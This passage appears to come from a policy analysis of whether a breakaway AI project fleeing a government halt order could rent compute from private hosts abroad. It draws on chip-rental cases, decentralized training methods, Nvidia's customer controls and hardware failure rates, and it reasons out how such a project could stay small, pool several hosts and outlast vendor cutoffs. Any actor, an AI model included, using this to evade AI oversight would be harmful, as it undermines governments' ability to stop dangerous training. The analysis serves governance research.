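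The converted miners with the most scattered sites have much less capacity. Bitdeer's AI load averages about 5 MW, judging by its AI revenue. Epoch AI notes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. That is about 1.4 kW per H100, so 5 MW would run about 3,500 H100s. If Bitdeer gave up every other customer, those chips could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in five to six months. A Grok 4-sized run would take more than 11 years.

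Bigger clusters are coming. CoreWeave (2026) reports more than 1.3 GW of contracted power outside the United States, including sites in India, Indonesia and Spain. Much of this may not be running yet, since just over 1.7 GW of the company's 4.6 GW of contracted power worldwide is active. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) reports that IREN's operating computing capacity rose 127% in the quarter to September 2026, and Air Street Press includes an order for 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips among the projects it counts as announced. Both companies are too closely tied to US law and US customers to be obvious refuges.

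Announcements can greatly overstate how much computing power is available. Of the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips that Air Street Press tracks, just under 5% were in use at the start of July 2026, and about 80% existed only as plans. Some of the largest plans outside the West, such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN project with up to 600,000 chips, also have government backing, so they are not examples of a private host acting alone.

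Private hosts own a modest share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese share is much lower than the 15% of cluster performance mentioned earlier because Epoch AI based the newer estimate on chip sales and left out smuggled chips.

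If the world total was about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, the remaining 24% or so would be nearly four million. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used roughly 600,000 of them. The rest belonged to neoclouds, state-backed projects, research centers and ordinary companies, and CoreWeave alone probably owned more than SpaceXAI. A fleeing project would want only a few thousand chips out of more than three million. But Epoch AI has no data on where these chips are, and most clusters that other researchers have located are in the United States.

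### How much is free

Air Street Press points out that a cluster's capacity is not always available. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. Rents for its older chips, including the H100, had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter. IBTimes AU's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave also raised its prices twice between July and September, first by 25% and then by 10%.

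The increase for older chips is more informative, because a fleeing project would look for those chips, and their owners would be cutting prices if there were a glut. But CoreWeave's customers are mostly large and well financed. A small cloud in Asia with a poor reputation may have idle racks even while CoreWeave turns buyers away, though nobody publishes a count of idle GPUs.

Converted miners' capacity is filling up too. IREN says customers have already contracted for all the capacity behind its $4 billion annual revenue target. A frontier AI lab has leased 191 MW from Riot at Rockdale until 2048, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*.

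The market as a whole has more slack. The five largest AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40% of the world total, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow. Other customers use most of the rest, and many of them rent by the hour or the month. A fleeing project could outbid them as their contracts ended. At the median price for AI cloud services given earlier, 4,000 H100s would cost about $46 million a year, which a breakaway group with a rich backer could pay. The group would probably have to rent them in batches from several hosts over some months.

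The newest chips cost far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center full of Nvidia's current Blackwell generation takes in nearly $200 million a month, about three times the earlier estimate for the same amount of power. A host with these chips could choose among many legitimate customers, so it would have little reason to take on a project fleeing a halt order.

### Whether several small hosts could work as one

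If no single host is large enough, a project might try to combine several. Until recently this was hardly possible for pretraining. The chips in a training run each work on part of the data, propose small changes to the model, and combine those changes before continuing. They repeat this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. According to *Agora* (2026), ordinary large-scale training depends on very fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. Small hosts in different countries have none of these. Internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, which develops decentralized training methods. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek v3's size in the usual way over home internet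 connections would take 5,000 years.

Newer methods require much less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, every site trains its own full copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then average the changes each has made to the shared starting model, and all resume training from the result. They can reduce the data further by rounding the numbers heavily and sending only the largest changes. Each site stores what it leaves out and adds it to a later message.

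Three projects show how quickly these methods have improved:

| Model | Size | Machines | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | 82.1% |
| SparseLoCo test (2025) | 8 billion weights | 15 sites with eight H200s each | 95.7% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights | Up to 20 sites with at least eight B200s each | 94.5% |

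In Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B run, each site trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, over links no faster than a good home connection. Compression made the updates more than 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a single data center on nearly twice as much text. The comparison shows that the method works, but it gives only a rough idea of how much quality is lost by training across separate sites, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data.

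Other tests support the same conclusion. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate mid-range GPUs over the internet. It also reports models of 7 and 9 billion weights that matched versions trained centrally on similar data. AIgazine reports that Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-weight model across data centers 1,000 km apart with no meaningful loss of performance, but gives no figures for the slowdown.

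All the published internet runs are small. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the same work in a day and a half. Performance also falls as sites are added. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation is that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a central one. Epoch AI considers frontier-sized training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that any such network will gather enough chips this decade.

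Epoch AI was considering volunteers and small operators with a few chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that companies with very large data centers are trying something quite different, since they own all the sites and can connect them with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run of this second kind, across a dozen sites with a total of 10 GW of power. A fleeing project would fall between the two, using perhaps five or ten commercial hosts with a few thousand chips each.

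For such a group, slow links would be a minor problem. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update to a model of DeepSeek v3's size would be about 18 gigabytes, which a data center with a 10-gigabit line could send in 15 seconds. Five hosts with 4,000 H100s each could then complete a GPT-4-sized run in about six weeks, even with the full loss measured for eight sites. A Grok 4-sized run would take them about three years. Finishing it within a year would require about 18 such hosts, and Heim and colleagues thought even ten would be very hard to find. Their doubts about splitting a run now apply more to the supply of hosts than to the technology.

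Pooling would also make the project harder to stop. On average, 16.9 sites contributed to each round of the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 took part at some point, so training continued as machines came and went. Similarly, if one of five hosts dropped a fleeing project, the other four could continue more slowly. But the project would be harder to keep secret, because every host would have a complete copy of the model and could steal it or hand it to investigators.

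Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than pretraining, because most of the computing goes to generating attempts, which needs little contact between sites. INTELLECT-2, a project to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, spread this generation over more than 800 machines. They didn't have to wait for one another because they could use a version of the model a few updates old. Together they used about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Inference needs no contact between sites, so a project that left with a finished model could rent two servers from each of a dozen small clouds and run a separate copy on each pair.

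## What happened when Chinese developers rented from private hosts abroad

Small clouds may together have enough chips for a fleeing project, but they must also be willing to host it. The best evidence on this comes from China. Since October 2022, US companies have generally needed a license to sell advanced AI chips there, and Chinese developers can't lawfully import Nvidia's best ones. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others therefore rented them from private companies in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere. These hosts supplied tens of thousands of chips even though the US government wanted to keep them from Chinese developers. The case only partly resembles a halt order, because no government had ordered the developers to stop their work.

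### Why renting was thought lawful

US export rules controlled where chips were shipped. Anyone shipping an advanced Nvidia chip to China needed a license, but a Malaysian company buying the same chip usually didn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. A developer in Beijing could then send data and code to the chip in Malaysia and download the finished model, without the chip ever entering China. Tom's Hardware describes this gap as intentional, because regulators wanted other countries to build their clouds on American chips.

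Export lawyers took the same view of at least one deal. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after signing up INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, as a customer. The lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the deal complied with US rules, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. Indosat's chief executive said he held American and Chinese customers to the same standard: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it."

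Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover rentals. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to cloud access, but the Senate did not pass it, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. The Biden administration had introduced the country caps on AI chips described earlier in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The gap remained until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the licensing rule mentioned earlier.

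Some forms of renting always carried legal risk. The chips had to stay out of China, and since 2023 US rules had also restricted shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*. A host that buys chips with a customer's money, for the customer's sole use, can be hard to distinguish from a front for that customer.

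### Hosts that grew to fit their customers

Several of the hosts were small or new to the business when they took on a Chinese customer.

| Host | Reported customer | Chips | Cost of the hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection (Japan) | Tencent | 5,000 B200 in Osaka | $272 million | Arrived in August 2025 |
| Datasection (Japan) | Tencent | 10,000 B300 in Sydney, as a first batch | $521 million | Announced in December 2025 |
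| Indosat (Indonesia) | INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million | Installed in October 2025 |
| Aolani (Malaysia) | ByteDance | 36,000 B200 | About $2.5 billion | Planned in 2026 |
| Nscale (United Kingdom) | Tencent | About 6,000 GB300 in Indonesia | Not published | Due in early 2027 |

Datasection, which used to sell marketing tools, signed a $406 million contract in July 2025 with a customer it has never named. The first chips reached Japan a month later. The Financial Times' sources identified the customer as Tencent, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. Tencent reportedly used a Tokyo intermediary, NowNaw, to reserve most of the first 15,000 chips for three years.

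Tencent doesn't seem to have paid extra for being a customer the US government disliked. Datasection's Osaka contract comes to $3.09 per B200 per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. Counting a B200 as 2.3 H100s, that is about $1.34 per H100, compared with a market rent of about $1.70 in October 2025. The comparison is rough, since the Osaka contract runs for three years and the market figure is for a one-year contract. But it suggests that hosts were competing for Chinese customers. They could do so openly while the law allowed it, so a project fleeing a halt order could not expect such a low price.

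Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. It also reserved the right to end the contracts if the United States changes its rules on dealing with China. It told the Financial Times that finding other customers might, at worst, interrupt its business for a week or so.

Aolani's plan was the most ambitious relative to the company's size. Aolani was founded in late 2023, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and had been renting H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. It owned roughly $100 million of hardware and planned to add 25 times as much, but it is unclear who would have paid for it. By the formula used earlier, 36,000 B200s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. CoreWeave's cluster, the fastest of those already installed, would need almost twice as long.

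Chinese developers also rented from European companies. Nscale, a British neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, had agreements worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. ByteDance was already using Nscale's data centers in Iceland and Norway and had been Nscale's largest source of revenue the previous year. The public learned of these deals only when the Financial Times reported them in December 2026. A fleeing project would benefit from similar secrecy, but its home state would search for it harder than anyone searched for ByteDance.

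According to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and ByteDance are the biggest customers of Southeast Asian data centers, and Chinese companies use this capacity especially for training. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited similar press reports about the two companies in a November 2026 letter to the Commerce Department. The reports are reasonable evidence that hosts allowed large-scale training, but neither account names the models or the sites, so they don't show how much of any particular model's training ran on rented chips.

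Datasection and Indosat each found a customer before buying the chips, and Aolani planned to expand the same way. None of them had thousands of advanced chips sitting idle. They grew quickly because they could expect Nvidia or a server maker to fill their orders. If suppliers refused to sell to a host because of its customer, that host could offer only the hardware it had already installed, which in Aolani's case was about $100 million worth.

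### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the largest publicly documented case, and the US government has since blacklisted it. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. Alice Huang founded it in Singapore in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Its 2024 accounts listed seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Alibaba lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and became its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

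Much of the hardware went to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. An investigation published in October 2025 put the value of Megaspeed's chips at about $2 billion. Bloomberg later calculated a total of at least $4.6 billion for the company and its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

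US authorities have confirmed far less than the press has reported. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published in mid-November, gives this sequence:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations, after its own monitoring had turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
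- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Huang, who was then chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments announced no charges. On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the six was Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according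 to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If both accounts are right, one part of the US government was allowing sales to Megaspeed while another was investigating it.

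Reuters obtained internal records of 110 deals and approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The largest, listed in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), include orders for about 3,450 servers with H100 chips and 3,070 with H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, these two orders total about 52,000 chips, more than CoreWeave's largest H200 cluster. Another order, dated a month after Nvidia's no-sell listing, was for $804 million of GB300 systems. But the records contain deposits, amendments and overlapping entries, and Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled or who had used the equipment.

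Customer deposits may explain how a company barely two years old could afford all this. Apex appears repeatedly in the records as a customer, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion in March 2025 alone. A person familiar with the arrangement told The Business Times that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and had taken some of their assets as security. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of Speedmatrix's orders. Megaspeed appears to have bought those servers for Apex, though the matching numbers may be a coincidence.

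None of these records shows that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Renting chips in Malaysia to an Alibaba subsidiary could have been lawful, but sending them on to China would not have been. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. That would be more serious than the rentals, but no authority has publicly confirmed the report or said how the chips got there.

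Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry, Nvidia and others had inspected it over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia also said that month that its own review had found no diversion. Megaspeed now says that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. According to Mint, Singaporean police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over server purchases but warned her for understating her role in the company, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

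The US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List at least 22 months after it began investigating the company and 17 months after Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. If Megaspeed had received all 52,000 chips and put them in one place, they could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over nine months. A fleeing project using a host this large would have had time to finish such a run before the government blacklisted the host.

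Part of the delay was deliberate, however. The Commerce Department paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The investigators were also trying to find out where chips had gone, which takes patience and evidence, rather than to stop a particular training run. A government that knew a forbidden run was under way would have a reason to act first and build its case later.

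Megaspeed had also begun to lose space before the blacklisting. By February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, a landlord, had given another cloud company 68.4 MW in Malaysia that it had earmarked for Megaspeed. Its reasons aren't public. Washington took about two years to reach a formal decision. Within ten days of the Entity List announcement, another landlord, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix because of it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

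### Aperia and Moonshot AI

Aperia Cloud Services, another official Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought 22 Dell servers with Nvidia's H800 chips, probably 176 chips in all. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Business Today summarises, the servers ended up with Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a Chinese company that Huang had founded. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the sale, but how the servers got to Shanghai is unclear. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

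Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025, citing concerns about diversion. That month, Singaporean authorities arrested Aperia's chief executive, whom they accuse of cheating the companies that sold it servers. The trial has not begun, and the executive denies the charges. Smuggling of this kind would be little use to a fleeing project, which needs the chips to stay where they are. But the case shows that prosecutors can use ordinary fraud law against the managers of a host that deceives a supplier about its customer, even in a country with no law on AI training.

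A government accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, by name, and in that respect it is the closest of these cases to a fleeing project. On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had copied the abilities of Anthropic's Fable model by training its own model on Fable's answers. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports.

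The allegation about Thailand remains thinly supported. Press accounts of Kratsios's statement give no chip count and name no Thai host. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day, and that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of Moonshot's new model because the two came out so close together. Those doubts concern the alleged copying, not the servers.

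Moonshot's later search for chips is more informative. CNBC's sources said Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips from European neoclouds, and one of them placed the talks after the White House accusation. Moonshot mainly wanted to run finished models, though one source said it was also interested in training. A GPT-4-sized training run would take about a month on 8,000 B200s. At least some European companies were evidently willing to discuss a large contract with a developer that the White House had just accused of theft. But talks commit neither side, and no signed contract is publicly known.

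### What a fleeing project would lack

These cases support the refuge view's claim that somebody will say yes. Companies in at least five countries accepted, or planned to accept, customers whom the US government wanted to keep away from advanced chips, and some reorganised their whole business around them. It is less clear that they would have accepted a customer whose work a government had expressly forbidden. Datasection sought American approval, Indosat made its support conditional on the rules, and both served these customers because they believed it was legal.

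A fleeing project would lack that legal cover, at least at home. Its host might still break no law in the host's country, and some hosts would probably accept that. But the customer would be openly defying a government, so the host's lawyers could give much less reassurance than in Tencent's case. The evidence on hosts that knowingly break rules is also poor, because nobody has proved that Megaspeed or Aperia did so.

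Many breakaway groups would lack the money too. Tom's Hardware puts the market rent for an H100 in August 2026 at about $2.80 an hour. At that rate, Apex's reported prepayments of $4.2 billion could pay for 4,000 H100s for more than 40 years. Prepayments also let hosts buy chips they could not otherwise afford. Chinese demand promised years of business as well. Enikos.gr's *Το μυστικό δίκτυο των μικροτσίπ* quotes a researcher in Singapore who credits that demand with the enormous scale of data center construction in Southeast Asia. A project that needs a few thousand chips for six months offers a host much less in return for a similar risk. A billionaire backer could make up for some of this, but not for the lack of repeat business.

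New chips would probably be the hardest thing to replace. The Chinese developers' hosts could order more whenever a customer's needs grew, and Megaspeed may have kept receiving them while under investigation. If the United States issued or supported a halt order, a host known to shelter the project could not count on getting new chips. It would have to serve the project with machines it already owned, and might have to turn away existing customers to do so.

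The Chinese companies also had a government that wanted them to succeed. Beijing publicly rejected accusations against them, and any American action against them would have strained relations with China. But Beijing's help had limits. After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing blocked their import to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. There is also no public sign that Beijing promised the foreign hosts any protection. A project fleeing a halt order, by contrast, would have its own government trying to stop it, and might have no other government to complain on its behalf.

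A fleeing project would have some advantages over Alibaba or ByteDance, since it could be much smaller and would need a host for months instead of years. If it brought a finished model, it could start on too few servers for suppliers to notice or satellite images to reveal. Megaspeed drew suspicion partly because it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and a project using a fiftieth as many chips might have escaped monitoring. The cases are therefore more encouraging for a small, hidden project than for a large one that its host must defend in public.

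Better evidence should arrive soon, because hosts that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses under the new US rule. Any that keep these customers without a license would be the first clear examples of private hosts defying a ban. If nearly all comply, hosts' willingness to serve Chinese companies so far probably depended on its being legal.

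## How far chip vendors can control a host they have already supplied

Nvidia can refuse to sell a host more chips, and in 2026 Nvidia and its distributors increasingly used that power to influence whom hosts serve. It has much less power over chips the host already has. Nvidia says it cannot switch them off, so it would have to wait until the host needed repairs, spare parts or new software. The host might not need any of these urgently for years, and a fleeing project may need the chips for only months.

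### Nvidia's customer rules in 2026

The first reported step was Nvidia's list of approved buyers in Asia. In July, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed sources, that more than half of Nvidia's previous customers there were not on the list. Excluded companies could reapply if they made changes. Nvidia had also tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan after pressure from Washington.

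By early November, Nvidia was reportedly also limiting whom its buyers could serve. Its sales staff had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. They apparently put nothing in writing. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) adds that the rule applied worldwide but only to new contracts. It also notes that the Financial Times had five unnamed sources and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule. According to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, CNBC later attributed a similar limit, half of a customer's GPUs, to Nvidia itself, which makes the original report more credible.

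Distributors then went further than Nvidia. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a November 26 CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that companies selling Nvidia chips would no longer supply a neocloud if any of its capacity went to Chinese customers. The US licensing rule on remote access had taken effect a week earlier, so the sellers had legal risks of their own. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply.

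Faisal also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia now wants a neocloud's customer list, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. This is the most weakly documented of the four measures, because Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms, and Faisal doesn't identify The Information's sources. As Faisal describes it, the right to take chips back applies to late construction, not to a host's choice of customers. Even if a contract let Nvidia reclaim chips from a host with a forbidden customer, Nvidia would need the host's cooperation or a local court to remove them.

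### Which hosts would obey

A neocloud that wants to grow has to keep buying chips, because customers move to newer ones and lenders expect the revenue they bring in. It also competes with other neoclouds for a limited supply. Official Nvidia partners get preferred access to the most sought-after chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also invests in some neoclouds. If a vendor cut off a growing neocloud for hosting a fleeing project, the project's fees would have to outweigh years of lost growth.

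The market's reaction in November suggests most hosts and sellers take these threats seriously. Stan reports that within a week of the new rule taking effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips were up for resale, many of them meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers. The hourly rent for a B300 fell about 7% in a month, to $7.19. But one Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

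A host that has stopped growing has much less to lose if a vendor refuses to sell it more chips. A host that rents out 4,000 H100s at the August 2026 market rate of about $2.80 an hour each takes in about $98 million a year, and the refusal wouldn't immediately reduce that income. If a fleeing project rented all the chips at double the rate for six months, the host would earn an extra $49 million. A company that planned to become ten times larger would probably turn this down, but an owner who meant to close or sell the business within a few years might accept.

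Nvidia's approved-buyer list may have created some candidate hosts. A company that has lost its right to buy has less reason to care what Nvidia thinks of its customers, though the chance to reapply leaves Nvidia some influence. Nobody has published the names of the excluded companies or the number of chips they own, and some may be traders with no data center. Nvidia also has less influence over landlords, because they buy no chips.

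Nvidia would first have to learn about the project. A customer list submitted before a purchase doesn't include customers who arrive after delivery, so a host could take in a fleeing project and have nothing to disclose until its next order. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smuggled chips had disappeared "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He was explaining how hardware had reached China, but a vendor that can't track its hardware is even less likely to know who rents it by the hour, so the home state would probably have to tell Nvidia where the project was.

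### Repairs, parts and software

An installed GPU can run without its maker's permission as long as it has electricity, cooling and working software. The host depends on its suppliers mainly for repairs. It usually has a support contract with the company that built its servers, which sends replacement parts and sometimes a technician. Without the contract, the host's own staff can still replace fans, power supplies and cables, and move working GPUs between servers. They can rarely repair a GPU whose processor or memory has failed, because both are sealed in one package that takes specialised equipment to open.

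Even repairs don't always require Nvidia. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia AI chips, one of them up to 500 a month. This market developed because owners of smuggled chips can't expect warranty service. A host in Malaysia or the Gulf might be able to use the same repairers, though shipping faulty chips to China could break export rules.

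Lawmakers already treat maintenance as a way to control installed chipmaking equipment. An earlier version of the Match Act, a US bill, would have banned servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The current version would instead require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing them, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. GPU vendors have less control through maintenance than ASML does, because ASML's machines have many moving and optical parts that its engineers must regularly adjust. A GPU server is much simpler, and an operator with thousands of identical servers can use some of them for parts.

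Software creates a weaker dependence on the vendor. The driver (the program through which a server controls its GPUs) and the firmware (low-level software stored on the hardware) both keep working after updates stop. A team that arrives with a working training program can keep using the versions it has already tested. New AI software may stop working with old drivers over several years, but a six-month project would be finished by then. Security is a more immediate concern, because a host without patches would be easier to hack, and both thieves and the home state's intelligence services would have reason to try.

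A host could also do without Nvidia's online monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the service watches for memory faults and other signs of a failing part, and checks that every server has the same drivers and firmware. Without it, the host could still diagnose individual servers with a separate Nvidia tool that runs locally, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Its staff would have more work and might miss some early warnings.

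### How quickly an unsupported cluster would shrink

Meta published useful data on failures in its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and blamed about 220 of them on GPUs or their memory. If every one of those 220 had permanently destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would be

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%.

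At that rate, a cluster of 4,000 chips with no replacements would shrink as follows:

| Time after the cut-off | Share still working | Chips still working |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 98% | About 3,930 |
| 6 months | 95% | About 3,810 |
| 1 year | 91% | About 3,640 |
| 3 years | 75% | About 3,010 |

A cluster like Naver's, with 4,000 newer chips, would need roughly nine weeks for a GPT-4-sized training run. Losing 70 chips in that time would delay the run by about a day. Even a three-year project would have most of its computing power left at the end, so wear alone would take a very long time to stop it.

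The host would need competent technicians, however, because a single dead GPU leaves an eight-GPU server incomplete. If failures were random and nobody moved working GPUs between servers, only about 47% of the servers would still have all eight after one year, and about 10% after three. Servers with seven working GPUs can do useful work, particularly inference, but they complicate a large training run. By combining working parts from broken servers, the host could keep most of its GPUs in complete servers.

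The 9% figure probably overstates permanent losses. Many GPU faults disappear after a restart, and a chip can keep working without a small damaged area of its memory. New clusters also tend to have more failures in their first months, while operators are still finding defective parts. Meta kept its chips doing useful training more than 90% of the time despite the interruptions.

Conditions at a fleeing project's host could be worse than at Meta's data centers. Heat, dust and unstable electricity shorten the life of electronics, and a poorly converted mining hall may have all three. Older chips may also fail more often than new ones, but Meta's 54-day record is too short to show this. Newer public figures on permanent failures are scarce. Nvidia should have much better data from its monitoring service, and a yearly failure rate for three- or four-year-old chips would be more useful than Meta's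 figures.

### Location checks and remote shutdown

Nvidia has firmly opposed any feature that would let it or a government turn off its chips remotely. It published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in response to proposals for mandatory "kill switches" and suspicions that its chips already had them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, August 2025). Nvidia argues that hackers could exploit such a switch and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

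This is Nvidia's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers, though no publicly known case contradicts it. But Nvidia has built limits on use into chips before. In 2021 it designed a gaming card to slow down when it detected Ethereum mining, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A vendor can therefore restrict what new chips do, but the restrictions can fail quickly. Adding one to chips already in use would be harder, because the host could refuse to install the update.

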